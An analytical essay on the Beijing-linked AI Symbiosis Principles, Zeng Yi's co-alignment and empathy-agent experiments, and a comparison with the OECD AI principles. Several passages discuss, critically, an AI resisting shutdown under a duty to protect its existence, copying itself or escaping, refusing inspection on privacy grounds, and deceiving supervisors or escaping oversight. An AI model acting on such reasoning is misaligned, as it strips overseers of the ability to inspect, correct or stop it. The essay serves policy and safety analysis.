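Under "Artificial Consciousness", developers should gradually build AI with different levels of consciousness. The drafters believe that a conscious system could make safer decisions because it would truly understand its situation. Whether or not they are right, they do not discuss a drawback of this goal, which is that it creates beings to whom the other principles assign duties. For example, a laboratory that makes 1,000 versions of a program and deletes 999 may have done something terrible if the versions are conscious, rather than just wasted some electricity.

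Zeng treats this as a practical research programme. His slides list his group's work on robots that recognise themselves in a mirror, robots that reproduce a human illusion about which hand is one's own, and a model of robot pain. Such experiments can show that a machine performs a function that in humans goes with a sense of self, but not that the machine feels anything, so a developer cannot use them to determine when the duties begin.

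### The golden rule and the right to survive

The principle of "Empathy" is a negative golden rule, under which humans should not do to other types of life what they would not want those types to do to humans. Confucius taught a similar rule for conduct between people, but it is harder to apply across kinds of being because it requires some knowledge of what the other party can mind. Most people would hate to have a stranger rewrite their memories. A developer who retrains an AI does something much like that, but the AI might not mind.

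Taken literally, the golden rule also conflicts with the principle just before it, "Respect for life". Humans do not want to be exploited, but that principle permits "humane and sustainable exploitation" of naturally evolved life such as animals and plants. So the golden rule must be intended to have exceptions, though it states none. If a cow's interests can give way to a human need for milk, someone could ask why an AGI's interests could not give way to a need for electricity.

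Under "Existence Protection", AGI and superintelligence "need to" protect their existence as long as this does not endanger the existence of humans or other intelligent beings. This wording makes survival a duty as well as a right. The duty ends if they break the law and a legal decision is then made not to keep them alive.

This resembles the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's science fiction. Asimov's robots must also protect themselves, but only when this does not conflict with human orders. The 2023 text, by contrast, requires the system to comply with laws and other constraints but includes no general duty to obey a human who tells it to stop.

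Humans have a matching duty towards AI as a group, which is not to threaten the survival of "the life groups of AGI and Superintelligence" for humanity's "overall benefit". The only exception is when both groups put humanity's survival at extreme risk. Read strictly, "both" means that the exception would not cover a deadly superintelligence if AGI were harmless. That would be absurd, so the wording is probably a slip in drafting or translation.

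The exceptions scattered through the 2023 Symbiosis Principles form a rough scale, on which a more drastic step usually needs a better reason:

| What humans want to do | What has to be true first |
|---|---|
| Disregard an AI's privacy | The AI poses an "actual challenge to human safety" |
| Disregard its dignity or autonomy | Respecting them would harm humans |
| End the life of one AI | It has broken the law, and a legal decision has followed |
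| End AGI and superintelligence as groups | They pose an extreme existential risk to humans |

Nearly every exception favours humans, so the partnership is less equal than the word "symbiosis" suggests. However, the principles do not present the exceptions as a scale, and there are gaps between the steps.

### Shutting down a dangerous system

Suppose an AGI runs a region's power grid. In one month it causes three blackouts, which kill forty people who depend on medical equipment at home. The AGI has broken no law, and nothing suggests that it threatens humanity as a whole. The operators want to shut it down permanently.

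The rule about extreme existential risk does not stop the operators from shutting the AGI down, because it protects groups and this is a single system. But if the AGI existed in 5,000 copies, all with the same fault, and there were no other AGIs, shutting down every copy would end the group. Thousands of deaths a year would be a catastrophe but would not come close to ending humanity, so on a plain reading the operators would have to leave the group alive. They could argue that saving lives is more than a matter of humanity's "overall benefit", but a rule that depended on this argument would be strange.

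For the single system, the obstacle to deletion is "Existence Protection". The AGI may not protect itself in ways that endanger human lives, so it cannot insist on staying in charge of the grid. But it could copy itself to a data centre where it controls nothing dangerous, which would keep people safe and preserve the AGI, as the principle requires. The text therefore supports removing the AGI from control of the grid much more clearly than it supports deleting it.

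Deletion would need a legal decision after a breach of the law, and here there was no breach. Similarly, human law may quarantine someone who has an infectious disease through no fault of their own, but it does not execute them. An AGI with an irreparable fault might likewise deserve confinement, at least if keeping it running somewhere safe is not too expensive, though the principles do not mention cost.

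The AGI might also deny that it did anything wrong. Under "Safety", AGI should not harm humans or stand by while they come to harm, except where following this rule would endanger human society. The AGI could claim that it cut power to one district to prevent a national grid collapse that would have killed thousands. If that is true, the exception may apply. The text does not specify who decides whether it is true, and leaving that decision to the AGI would be unwise.

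A pause would avoid much of the trouble. If the operators can save a complete copy of the AGI and restart it later, switching it off is closer to sedation than to death. They could switch it off at once and let a court decide whether to delete it. This would fit the golden rule, since most people accept that the police may arrest a dangerous suspect before trial. But the principles never define "existence", and they include no duty for the AGI to accept a pause. An AGI that believed being switched off would end its existence could think it had a duty to escape.

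Chinese state texts are firmer about human control. The Ethical Norms of 2021 give people the right to stop an AI system at any time, and the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 lists as a risk a model that keeps running after a user tells it to stop. The state texts differ from the principles partly because they were written for existing systems. But if living AI ever arrives, a judge trying to follow both the principles and the state texts would have to decide whether people still have the right to stop a machine that is alive. "Legal Adaptation" makes humans responsible for writing a law to settle this, though under the principle on cooperation AI should have a say in it.

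### Inspecting a system without its consent

Researchers can record the numbers inside an AI system while it works and look for patterns associated with, for example, deception. Suppose a laboratory wants to do this every month with an AGI that has behaved well for a year, and the AGI objects that its internal states are private.

Its objection has support in the text. Humans should respect the privacy of AGI as long as it brings no "actual challenge to human safety", and there is no sign of such a challenge after a good year. However, "Creators' responsibility" requires humans to check and verify the intelligent life they help to build, and "Mutual Trust" calls for an appropriate degree of transparency.

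The word "actual" causes the difficulty. The laboratory wants to inspect the AGI to find out whether it is dangerous, but the exception applies only if it is already dangerous, so a well-hidden threat would get the most protection. If the wording were "possible challenge", the laboratory could always inspect, and the AGI's privacy would have very little protection.

The principles offer a compromise on AGI privacy. When an AGI's privacy affects humans, it must explain itself and communicate well enough to gain their trust. This may be enough for minor matters, such as an AGI wanting to keep its drafts of a poem private. But an explanation is weak evidence when the system giving it is suspected of lying. Zeng's list of long-term risks from self-evolving AI includes the AI changing its goals or learning to cheat humans without their noticing. In the same slides, he insists on keeping meaningful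 and sufficient human control, which is hard to do if humans know only what the AI tells them.

The AGI's memory may also contain other people's secrets. If 200,000 patients have told it about their illnesses, an inspection could expose what they said. "Respect for Privacy" forbids an AGI to share private human information without explicit informed consent, so the AGI could refuse the inspection on the patients' behalf even if it had no privacy of its own. The laboratory can partly meet this objection by searching for signs of deception without reading the conversations, if its methods are good enough.

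Because creators check what they "participate in building", the best reading of the text is probably that they could inspect an AGI thoroughly before it becomes a member of society and more sparingly afterwards. This would work for a system that stayed the same, but one that keeps learning may be quite different a year later.

Another solution would be a law that lets an AGI refuse inspection but then bars it from power grids, laboratories and other places where a hidden fault could kill people. Similarly, a pilot who refuses a medical examination keeps their privacy but has to stop flying. "Constraint mechanisms" would oblige the AGI to accept such a law. The principles do not include this proposal, but nothing in them forbids it. It might not be enough for a superintelligence, because a system that can persuade people to act for it may be dangerous even without access to anything else.

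The text also treats very similar beings differently, such as a digital human and an AGI running on neighbouring computers. The digital human counts as essentially human, so an AGI may not use the digital human's private information without explicit informed consent. Humans owe the AGI only a general respect for its privacy, which lapses when safety is at stake. Yet under the shared principles, nobody should lose their autonomy because of the form their intelligence takes. Descent from a human may be the intended justification for the difference, but the text does not argue for it.

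### If AI is never alive

One objection to human duties toward AI is that AI may never be alive or able to feel. A duty to respect the privacy of a machine with no inner life would be pointless, and people could die if it kept inspectors from finding a fault.

The 2023 principles describe machine intelligence, which includes the vast majority of current AI, as a "seemingly intelligent" tool for processing information, without life. They do not give a chatbot a right to privacy or forbid a company to switch it off. Zeng's 2020 slides make much the same point about understanding, and his later slides add that a machine that only seems intelligent may be very risky.

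The objection is stronger against the way the text draws the line. It defines AGI and superintelligence by ability, then simply states that both have life. Elsewhere it describes the members of the society as "sentient", "conscious" or "intelligent", which mean different things. A machine might match humans at every testable task and still feel nothing, and the drafters would then have to explain why it deserves more than machine intelligence does.

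Without a test for life, companies could also abuse the distinction between machine intelligence and AGI, because they would be classifying their own systems. A company could try to keep inspectors out by claiming that its product had become an AGI and was entitled to privacy, or it could keep calling a system that really did suffer machine intelligence and work it without limit.

The drafters could fairly answer that they are preparing for a possible future and expect to revise the text. On that view, most of the duties are conditional and say how humans should treat AI if it comes to life. Someone who thinks living AI very unlikely can accept such duties, just as a country without volcanoes can agree on what to do in an eruption. It is even useful to work out the conflicts over shutdown and inspection before any AI has a say in them.

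"Artificial Consciousness" does not fit this defence, because it calls for developers to bring that future about. A developer who doubts that AI can be conscious, or who fears making it conscious, could accept the other 21 principles as preparation but reject this one.

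## The argument that symbiosis would make superintelligence safe

Zeng and his co-authors predict that an AI more intelligent than humans in every way will probably also be kinder. This prediction is weak, because intelligence does not obviously lead to kindness. Their proposal that developers build empathy into AI while people can still control it is more promising, but the group's published experiments test parts of it only in small artificial settings.

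### The altruism argument

The argument takes up just two sentences of the 2023 Symbiosis Principles, on the website of the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance. Written out in full, it goes like this:

1. Superintelligence surpasses humans in every cognitive function.
2. Social intelligence, including empathy and altruism, is one of these functions.
3. So superintelligence will probably far surpass humans in empathy and altruism.
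4. If humans find their proper place in nature and manage their relations with other intelligent life well, they can be confident about their future in a symbiotic society.

The opening premise restates the drafters' definition of superintelligence. If altruism is a cognitive function, an AI that out-plans and out-argues every human but cares about nobody is not a superintelligence in their sense, but it would be just as dangerous. The argument therefore also has to show that the most capable systems people actually build will be altruistic, which a definition can't establish.

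The drafters are fairly cautious about the conclusion. They write that superintelligence will "likely" surpass humans in altruism, and they make coexistence depend on how humans behave. They also warn that if humans cannot live in harmony with existing life, new kinds of intelligent life are less likely to be able to live in harmony with humans.

The prediction is separate from their demand that developers make advanced AI at least as empathic and altruistic as humans. If the prediction were certain, this demand would be nearly pointless, because AI would become altruistic as it became more intelligent. The demand makes sense as a precaution in case the prediction is wrong.

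A laboratory that trusted the prediction could build the most capable system possible and expect it to be kind, but one that accepted the demand would have to hold back even a brilliant system if it showed no concern for people.

### Understanding feelings and caring about them

Empathy covers at least two abilities. *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task* (Feng, Zeng and Lu, 2022) describes cognitive empathy as imagining or inferring another's state, and affective empathy as being directly affected by another's emotions. Altruism differs from both because it means helping others at some sacrifice to oneself.

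Superintelligence would plausibly surpass humans at working out what humans feel, but whether it would care depends on its motives. A swindler who telephones pensioners needs a great deal of cognitive empathy to know what frightens them and whom they trust, and he will probably do better if their distress doesn't bother him. More intelligence would make him better at reading people without giving him any reason to stop. *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy* (2023), which argues that machines need empathy to become moral, compares the brains of psychopaths with average ones because people can differ greatly in how much others' suffering affects them.

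Zeng and colleagues concede much of this in their 2025 paper. They say that theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want and feel, would help a superintelligence understand human intentions, but that the system could also use it to deceive and manipulate people and to escape oversight. They cite a study which found that language models can already induce false beliefs in other agents. They propose combining theory of mind with principled constraints, real-time human oversight and "self-other resonance", by which an AI would register harm to others much as it registers harm to itself. This plan is reasonable, but it no longer relies on the idea that better social intelligence brings altruism by itself.

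Affective empathy can also be biased. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024) note in *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms* that people's empathy can favour relatives and members of their own group and so interfere with fair decisions. An AI with strong empathy could still neglect humans if it felt most strongly for other AIs.

There is still a good case for wanting AI to care, as a fable by Conitzer illustrates. In it, humans who serve ants spear an anteater, feel deeply satisfied and return to their colonies. When the ants later begin to die in large numbers without an obvious cause, the humans keep doing their tasks well and are not especially troubled. An AI might similarly do every job people gave it and ignore a disaster that nobody had asked it to address.

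### Whether intelligence brings good goals

According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A system could be brilliant at physics, planning and persuasion and use those skills to make as many paper clips as possible. It would understand that people objected, and might use that knowledge to get around them.

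The thesis implies that intelligence alone is not enough reason to expect altruism, so a defender of the prediction needs another reason, such as how developers train the system. It does not show that superintelligence will probably be indifferent to people, because it is only about what is possible.

Zeng and colleagues do not address the thesis by name, but their paper contains material for several replies. They see "no reasonable logic" by which a superintelligence would keep conventional human values, since it would be able and willing to improve on them. They expect it to replace a human-centred value system with one for the whole symbiotic society. However, a system that revises its values needs some standard for what counts as an improvement. A system that already cares about living things may come to care about more of them, but it is hard to see why reflection would lead one that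 cares only about paper clips to care about humans.

Another reply draws on a history of morality that Zeng and colleagues adopt. In this account, morality grew out of mammals' care for their offspring and gradually spread to mates, kin and larger groups. Anxiety about separation and exclusion pushed animals towards social behaviour, and affection and approval rewarded it. This explains how intelligent beings can come to care about one another, but it attributes that care to their motives rather than their intelligence, and an AI has no offspring or mammalian past. Zeng and colleagues conclude that developers must build in the relevant capacities, which is the same design demand as before.

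They also argue that an AI needs a sense of self before it can think, understand or be moral. Adapting a teaching of the Chinese philosopher Wang Yangming, they say that AI has neither good nor evil before training, and that training on human data gives it both. Human feedback is then supposed to teach it to know good from evil, but they think this fails because present AI does not really understand anything.

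They may be right that a system with no understanding of harm can't be trusted to avoid it in unfamiliar situations. But understanding harm is not enough to make a system safe, since a torturer has a self and knows what pain is, and still inflicts it. A sense of self could even make an AI more dangerous by giving it interests to defend against the people trying to correct it.

### The example that humans set

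The last step of the altruism argument makes human conduct part of the safety plan. Zeng and colleagues write that the data people provide and how they live with nature and interact with AI will "fundamentally determine" how superintelligence treats humanity. For this to be true, kindness to a pig today must somehow be able to affect what a machine does to a human decades later.

An AI trained on human records might imitate people and learn that a more intelligent species may use a less intelligent one as it likes. Ending cruel farming would then set a better example, though the data would still include records of centuries of cruelty. But Zeng and colleagues also hope that superintelligence will learn morality from human societies while discarding human biases and selfishness. A superintelligence that can do this doesn't need humans to set a perfect example, and for one that can't, a few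 decades of better behaviour may not be enough.

A superintelligence could also judge people by how they treat the weak and treat them the same way. Reciprocity works among humans partly because each side can help or hurt the other, but a superintelligence might need nothing from humans. Zeng and colleagues quote Bostrom's comparison with gorillas, whose fate depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Gorillas eat mostly plants and do little harm to other species, yet people still cut down their forests.

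Zeng and colleagues answer that gorillas cannot effectively shape human behaviour, while humans have the opportunity and the duty to shape superintelligence. This important difference is a reason to design the machine well, but not to expect it to reward good conduct.

Researchers at the Institute of Psychology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences have proposed a more direct kind of reciprocity. Gu (2025) reports that in their "Human–AI Empathy Loop", an AI first expresses empathy, which makes people more likely to respond with empathy. That could make people kinder to machines, but an AI that only imitates concern could start the loop just as well.

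People have good reasons to treat animals better whatever happens with AI, but it is very uncertain whether doing so would protect humans from superintelligence.

### Super Co-alignment

Zeng and colleagues posted *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* on 24 April 2025 and had posted a fifth version by 28 June. The paper is a research proposal that relies less on the prediction about altruism and more on deliberate design, with humans changing their values as well. *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*, initiated in Japan, also offers symbiosis as a response to the risk of advanced AI that people cannot control.

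A common method of aligning AI with human values is to have people rate a model's answers, then train the model to give more answers like the highly rated ones. This becomes unreliable when the AI knows far more than the people rating it, so researchers have tried using weaker AI to supervise stronger AI. In one experiment, a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised the much stronger GPT-4, which still showed much of its full ability. Zeng and colleagues, who cite this experiment, object that a strong model may deceive a weak supervisor, and that a real superintelligence might see no reason to remain a learner.

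In co-alignment, both sides adjust. AI learns to understand and care about humans, while humans revise their own values to suit a society that includes advanced AI. The proposal has four components, in this order:

1. **Intrinsic alignment.** Developers give AI self-awareness, the ability to reflect on itself, and empathy, so that it avoids harm because it cares about others.
2. **Explainable automatic alignment.** Automated tools look for cases in which the AI's values differ from people's, locate the cause inside the system and help correct it. People also learn from what the tools reveal.
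3. **Adaptive human values.** Humans revise their values as AI and society develop, and the AI adjusts its safeguards to keep up.
4. **Repeated adjustment.** The AI's own motives, outside supervision and ethical red lines continue to correct one another as the system changes.

Zeng and colleagues want AI to have both inner motives and outside rules, and a hospital example shows why. Suppose an AI must never turn off a patient's ventilator, but a nurse asks it to cut the power to that patient's room. An AI that only follows the rule might obey, because the rule doesn't mention power. An AI that understood why the rule existed would object. But if two patients needed the last ventilator, empathy for both would not settle who should get it, so the hospital would need to give the AI a rule for who has priority.

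Zeng and colleagues want to start while AI is still controllable, and compare the process to teaching a child. The AI would first learn to perceive its own body, gain experience and recognise the effects of its actions. It would then learn to distinguish itself from others, imagine their point of view and share their feelings. Moral intuition and reasoning are supposed to develop from these abilities. As the AI became stronger, it would remember what being harmed was like and so keep its concern for weaker beings.

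The comparison with a child overlooks that a child already has social instincts when its parents start teaching it and cannot rewrite its own mind. Zeng and colleagues expect AI to keep improving itself, so they need evidence that empathy would survive many rounds of changes, but the paper reports no test of this.

If most people thought in 2040 that deleting a conscious AI was harmless, an AI permanently aligned to their values would keep treating it as harmless even after people had changed their minds. Co-alignment would allow those values to change, but some existing methods could too. In the assistance games that Zeng and colleagues discuss, an AI remains uncertain about what people want and keeps learning from them. Co-alignment differs in that the AI also influences what people should want.

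The riskiest part of the proposal is that a system able to out-argue any human would help shape the values by which humans judged it. Zeng and colleagues try to limit the danger by setting inviolable red lines and leaving ultimate decisions to humans. Yet they want AI to rebuild its own safety boundaries as values change, and they expect superintelligence to escape effective human oversight unless somebody finds better methods. They don't explain how humans would keep final authority over such a system.

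They also describe a superintelligence that "remains fundamentally human-centric" just after arguing that it would replace the human-centric value system. They may mean that it would keep caring about humans while extending its concern to others. But this leaves open whose needs would come first in a conflict, such as when a city and a group of AIs need the same electricity.

Zeng and colleagues admit that there is "no guarantee" of harmony, and that failure by either side would mean failure overall. They still think that if humans changed their values, superintelligence would have good reasons to live in harmony with them. This might be true if the superintelligence cared about fairness, but otherwise it would hardly treat the change in human values as a reason.

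### Teaching machines to feel pain and help

Zeng and colleagues cite two studies from their own laboratory as early evidence that empathy can make AI put others first. The work began with simpler models, including a software agent that Feng and colleagues built in 2022. The agent moves around a grid and constantly predicts where its next move will take it. When it hits a dangerous object, the damage causes a command to move right to take it left instead. The prediction fails, which raises a number representing "artificial pain" above zero and turns the agent red.

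The agent also sees its own colour. Over 100 rounds of training, its network links seeing red with being in pain. When it later sees a second agent turn red, the same pain neurons fire. It then learns to reach a switch that opens a way out for the other agent, which ends the pain for both. The task resembles an experiment in which rats learned to free trapped companions.

Feng and colleagues report which neurons fired during the rescue, but do not compare the rescue rate with another method's. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, at least when both agents show pain in exactly the same way. *AI with Cognitive Empathy for Reducing Safety Risks of Others* (2022) introduces another of the group's models, which uses theory of mind to help other agents avoid danger.

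### When helping has a price

Zhao and colleagues gave the agent 10 points for reaching its own goal and took away 1 point for every step, so it lost points by making a detour to rescue the other agent. They set its empathy level by adding inhibitory connections that kept its emotion neurons from firing, and gave its empathic reward a large weight in learning.

After training at an empathy level of 95%, the agent helped in every episode. Out of every 10 episodes, it helped in 5 to 9 at 70%, 3 to 6 at 45%, and none at 10%. Zhao and colleagues compare this pattern with psychological findings that more empathic people give more weight to others' interests. The resemblance is weak evidence that the model works like a human brain, because they define the agent's preference for altruism as the empathic share of its total reward, which rises almost automatically when they raise the empathy level.

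Zhao and colleagues also tested whether another agent could exploit the helper by pretending to be in pain. In 10 trials with an empathy level of 95%, the helper gave real help 124 times and fell for a trick 63 times, and it reached its own goal in only 4 trials. When they made it check whether the other agent's surroundings were really dangerous, it was no longer fooled and reached its goal in all 10 trials. They acknowledge that the tricks were easy to detect and that cleverer ones would be harder to counter. A human who wanted to misuse an empathic AI would probably be much better at faking an emergency.

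A second task involved three agents and ten snowdrifts. When one agent cleared a drift, all three earned 6 points, but the agent that cleared it lost 4. An agent therefore gained a net 2 points by clearing a drift and 6 if another agent cleared it, but no agent earned anything if they all waited.

| Method | Average number of drifts cleared, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues' network, full empathy | about 8.5 |
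| Agents that share their rewards | 6.71 |
| Agents that dislike unequal rewards | 6.2 |
| Empathic DQN, which imagines itself in the other's place | 4.59 |
| DQN, a standard method of learning from rewards | 4.28 |
| Zhao and colleagues' network, no empathy | about 0.3 |

In the last row, the group's own network without empathy did far worse than the standard method, so the two must differ in other ways as well. The rise from 0.3 to 8.5 within the same network is therefore better evidence of empathy's effect than the comparison with the standard method.

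Some results fit badly with the hope that good conduct by humans will bring good conduct from AI. In a two-agent version of the experiment, an agent with 75% empathy cleared less of the snow when its partner had full empathy, and more when its partner rarely cleared any. Superintelligence may behave quite differently from these agents.

Empathy also depended on what the agents could see. When each saw only the 3×3 area around it, even fully empathic agents cleared just 6.8 drifts. This points to a more general problem with making an AI help others to relieve the pain it feels on their behalf. It might also relieve that pain by looking away or switching off the sensor. The agents in these experiments did not have those options, but a superintelligence probably would.

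Zhao and colleagues also used two Nao robots. One learned to link the forced bending of its arm with pain, and called out "Stop it!" when someone bent the other's arm. The researchers fed the other robot's joint signals directly into the first robot's network, rather than having it recognise the scene through a camera. Detecting that a human is suffering would be much harder.

### The child in the vat

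The most instructive experiment is based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a large water vat to save a child who had fallen in. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind*, turned the story into a set of grid puzzles. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for each step. It earns nothing directly for saving a person or leaving a vat unbroken.

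Instead, the agent learns to estimate the value of different situations under many randomly generated goals. A situation that leaves few options, such as being stuck in a vat, scores badly under most of them. Before acting, the agent compares the action with doing nothing. It counts any loss of value to itself as damage, and any change in the value of the other person's position as a benefit or harm to that person. The rewards are then combined:

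total reward = (task reward − α × damage + β × benefit to the other) ÷ ((α + β) ÷ 2)

The weights α and β set how much damage and effects on others count in the agent's decisions. Suppose both are 10, breaking a vat causes 0.3 of damage, and freeing a person brings a benefit of 0.5. Breaking a vat to free someone scores (−0.01 − 3 + 5) ÷ 10, or about 0.2, so it is worth doing. Breaking an empty vat scores about −0.3, so the agent should walk around it.

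The results follow this logic closely:

| Puzzle | Measure | DQN, task reward only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty vat on the short route | Vats left whole | 3.8% | 99.2% |
| Person in a vat on the short route | People rescued | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Person in a vat away from the route | People rescued | 0% | 99.8% |
| Several vats, and the best rescue needs a detour | People rescued | 3.5% | 99.7% |

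In the second puzzle, the standard DQN agent rescued almost everyone although nothing in its reward concerned people. It broke the vat to take a shortcut, and the person inside happened to benefit. Someone who tested it only on this puzzle would have concluded that it was altruistic. Moving the vat off the route exposed the mistake. Empathic DQN had a similar weakness and did poorly when a rescue needed a detour.

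When the reward included the damage penalty but not empathy, the agent left people in their vats. With empathy but no damage penalty, it smashed nearly every empty vat on its route in the simplest puzzle. Changing the weights of these two terms made less difference once they were high enough, but when both were 1, the agent sometimes broke empty vats to save time.

Tong and colleagues concede that their puzzles are too simple and that their method does not depend on the agent understanding human morality. The agent adds up rewards on a grid of 35 squares. It sees the whole grid, and the trapped person never moves or asks for anything. The Super Co-alignment paper therefore overstates this study's result when it cites it, along with the work of Zhao and colleagues, as a first demonstration of "moral intuition and reasoning driven by empathy".

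Toy tasks like these can show that a training method produces a certain behaviour and can expose failures with few resources, as they did with the shortcut and the fake distress, but they cannot show that the behaviour would survive in a system that understands it is being tested or can change its own reward. They also do not support the prediction that altruism increases with intelligence. Zhao and colleagues moved the same kind of network from complete selfishness to constant helping by changing its empathy level, so altruism in their experiment depended on a setting the designers chose, which is a very small example of what the orthogonality thesis predicts.

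### Zeng's public warnings

In July 2023 Zeng addressed the United Nations Security Council at its first meeting on the risks of AI. He warned that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the near and long term. He said that present models could not be trusted as responsible agents to help humans make decisions, and that humans should always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. He also called on the United Nations to produce an international framework for AI.

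He said that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humans". This remark is hard to reconcile with the altruism argument that he, Lu and Sun had posted six months earlier, since an AI far more altruistic than humans would not need practical reasons to protect them. It fits better with Super Co-alignment, where humans have to earn good treatment and might not get it. The 2025 paper also treats extinction as a serious risk and cites the *Statement on AI Risk*, a public warning from 2023, to show that experts are concerned about it.

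His recent public remarks focus more on cooperation between countries. Global Times reported that at a seminar in Beijing on 15 July 2026, he said high-income countries were much better prepared for AI risks than others, and that the UN was uniquely placed to provide a central platform for governance. He and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge also led a programme that produced the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), with contributors from companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei.

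In his July 2026 article for Global Times, where he is listed as a professor at Renmin University of China, he discussed the theme of that month's World AI Conference, "Intelligent Partners, Co-creating the Future". He wrote that the theme raised the deeper question of whether AI could become "a genuine partner for humanity", and that answering it required global collaboration rather than one country's technological dominance. The rest of the article covers Chinese policy and international institutions, including an agreement by 29 countries to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

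Zeng did not answer his own question. Governments could help by sharing safety tests or agreeing not to release systems that fail them, but an agreement between countries cannot make a machine care about people.

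## How the Beijing and OECD principles differ in their text

The Beijing AI Principles and the OECD AI Principles agree on most subjects. Both call for AI that benefits people and the environment, respects privacy and other rights, treats people fairly and works safely. Only the OECD text refers to democratic values and the rule of law, and only the Beijing text refers to an AI race, superintelligence and symbiosis.

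### The OECD text as it now stands

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has five principles for everyone involved with AI and five recommendations for governments. In their present wording, the principles cover:

- Growth, sustainable development and well-being. AI should bring good outcomes "for people and the planet", such as less inequality and better protection of nature.
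- The rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy. Safeguards should include human oversight.
- Transparency and explainability. People should know when they are dealing with AI, and anyone it harms should get the information needed to challenge its output.
- Robustness, security and safety. Systems should work properly even under foreseeable misuse, and people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that misbehaves.
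- Accountability. Organisations should answer for their systems, keep records that make decisions traceable, and manage risks at every stage.

Under the recommendations, governments should invest in research, widen access to data and computing power, and adopt flexible policies that work across borders. They should also prepare workers for change and cooperate internationally.

The OECD defines who owes these duties, whereas most of the Beijing principles do not specify who must act. "AI actors" are the people and organisations that play an active part in a system's lifecycle, including those that only operate it. "Stakeholders" also include everyone the system affects. A food-delivery platform that buys its dispatch software from another company is therefore an AI actor, and its riders are stakeholders. If the software marks a rider as late and cuts his pay, the platform should give him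 the information he needs to contest the decision.

The OECD text is also vague in places. Systems should not pose "unreasonable" risks, mechanisms for overriding them should exist "as appropriate", and plain explanations are due only "where feasible and useful". A company that wants to avoid explaining itself could use these phrases much as it could use "sufficiently" in the Beijing text.

### What the revisions changed

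In November 2023 the OECD updated its definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that the text covers generative AI. A broader revision followed on 3 May 2024. The G20, which includes China, had based its own principles on the original wording, so readers can see what changed by comparing the revised OECD text with the annex issued by the G20 (2019).

| Subject | Wording of 2019 | Wording since May 2024 |
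|---|---|---|
| Heading of the principle on values | Human-centred values and fairness | Rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy |
| Human control | "Capacity for human determination" | Human agency and oversight, and ways to override, repair or retire a system |
| Explanations | Plain information on the factors and logic, so that people can challenge a result | Plain information "where feasible and useful", and a separate duty to provide information for a challenge |
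| Environment | Protecting natural environments | The same, with environmental sustainability as a further aim |
| False information | No clause | Address misinformation that AI amplifies, while respecting freedom of expression |
| Misuse | Safe operation under foreseeable misuse | The same, with safeguards against deliberate and accidental misuse |

The original OECD principle already called for AI actors to respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, although the new heading makes the OECD text look more different from the Beijing text than it did in 2019. The OECD's additions on the environment and on stopping a system bring the two texts closer together. The 2019 Beijing text already called for ways to withdraw a service when something unexpected happens.

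Under the revised wording on explanations, the people affected can expect to learn about the sources of the data as well as the logic, but a company may argue that a plain explanation isn't feasible. That argument was harder to make under the 2019 wording, though companies could still appeal to the context and the state of the art.

### Adherents and reporting

Forty-two countries signed up to the OECD principles in May 2019, according to OECD slides: the 36 OECD members at the time and Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Colombia and Costa Rica later became OECD members. Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine had also signed up by December 2023, bringing the total to 46. The European Union became the 47th adherent in 2024, according to an OECD press release (2024).

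The OECD Recommendation probably now has 48 adherents. Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) reports that Saudi Arabia adhered in June 2025 and is one of ten adherents outside the OECD. Adding the 38 OECD members gives 48. The OECD's undated overview page gives 47, which may not include Saudi Arabia. These sources do not name China among the non-member adherents.

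An OECD recommendation is a political commitment and is not legally binding, but the OECD expects adhering governments to do their best to carry it out. The main check is a twice-yearly survey in which the OECD invites contact points in about 70 jurisdictions to report new national AI policies for a public database. According to an implementation report by the OECD (2024), the database held 1,020 initiatives by January 2024, of which adhering governments and the European Union had reported 850. By then, 41 of the 46 adhering governments had a national AI strategy.

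These figures measure government activity but not what the policies achieved. A country could report a strategy, a committee and a training programme while its banks still used biased software to refuse loans. According to the OECD's report, monitoring and evaluation of national strategies are still rare. In February 2026, the OECD added an index that measures national AI capabilities and tracks progress in implementing the Recommendation (OECD, 2026).

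The next full report to the OECD's governing council is due by May 2029, with further reports at least every ten years after that. Ten years is a long time in AI, given that the 2019 text needed a new definition after four years and wider changes after five.

The OECD principles do not require companies to report to the OECD. Companies can report on their AI practices through a separate, voluntary framework that the OECD runs for the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7, a smaller group of rich democracies, launched in 2023. IT-Online's *OECD launches streamlined Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026) reports that more than 50 companies have pledged to take part. The framework helps to monitor how companies apply the process's code of conduct, so a developer's report under it is not evidence that the OECD has checked the developer against the five principles.

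The OECD text has had a clearer influence on law than the Beijing text. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both use the OECD's updated definition of an AI system. The definition determines which products a law covers, but using it doesn't turn the OECD's five principles into law or require a legislature to accept any of the values.

### Who speaks in each text

Governments adopted the OECD text, while universities, research institutes and an industry alliance endorsed the Beijing text. AGORA classifies the OECD (2024) text as applying primarily to government rather than the private sector. Governments did make the commitment, but the five principles also call on companies and other AI actors to act.

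In May 2019, governments adopted the OECD principles, while the Beijing principles came from research bodies, though ones with close ties to the Chinese government. This reverses the usual picture of China and the West. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du 2025), a business dissertation, for example, contrasts a "state-centric" Chinese model with a rights-based European one and a market-driven American one. That contrast may still hold for legislation.

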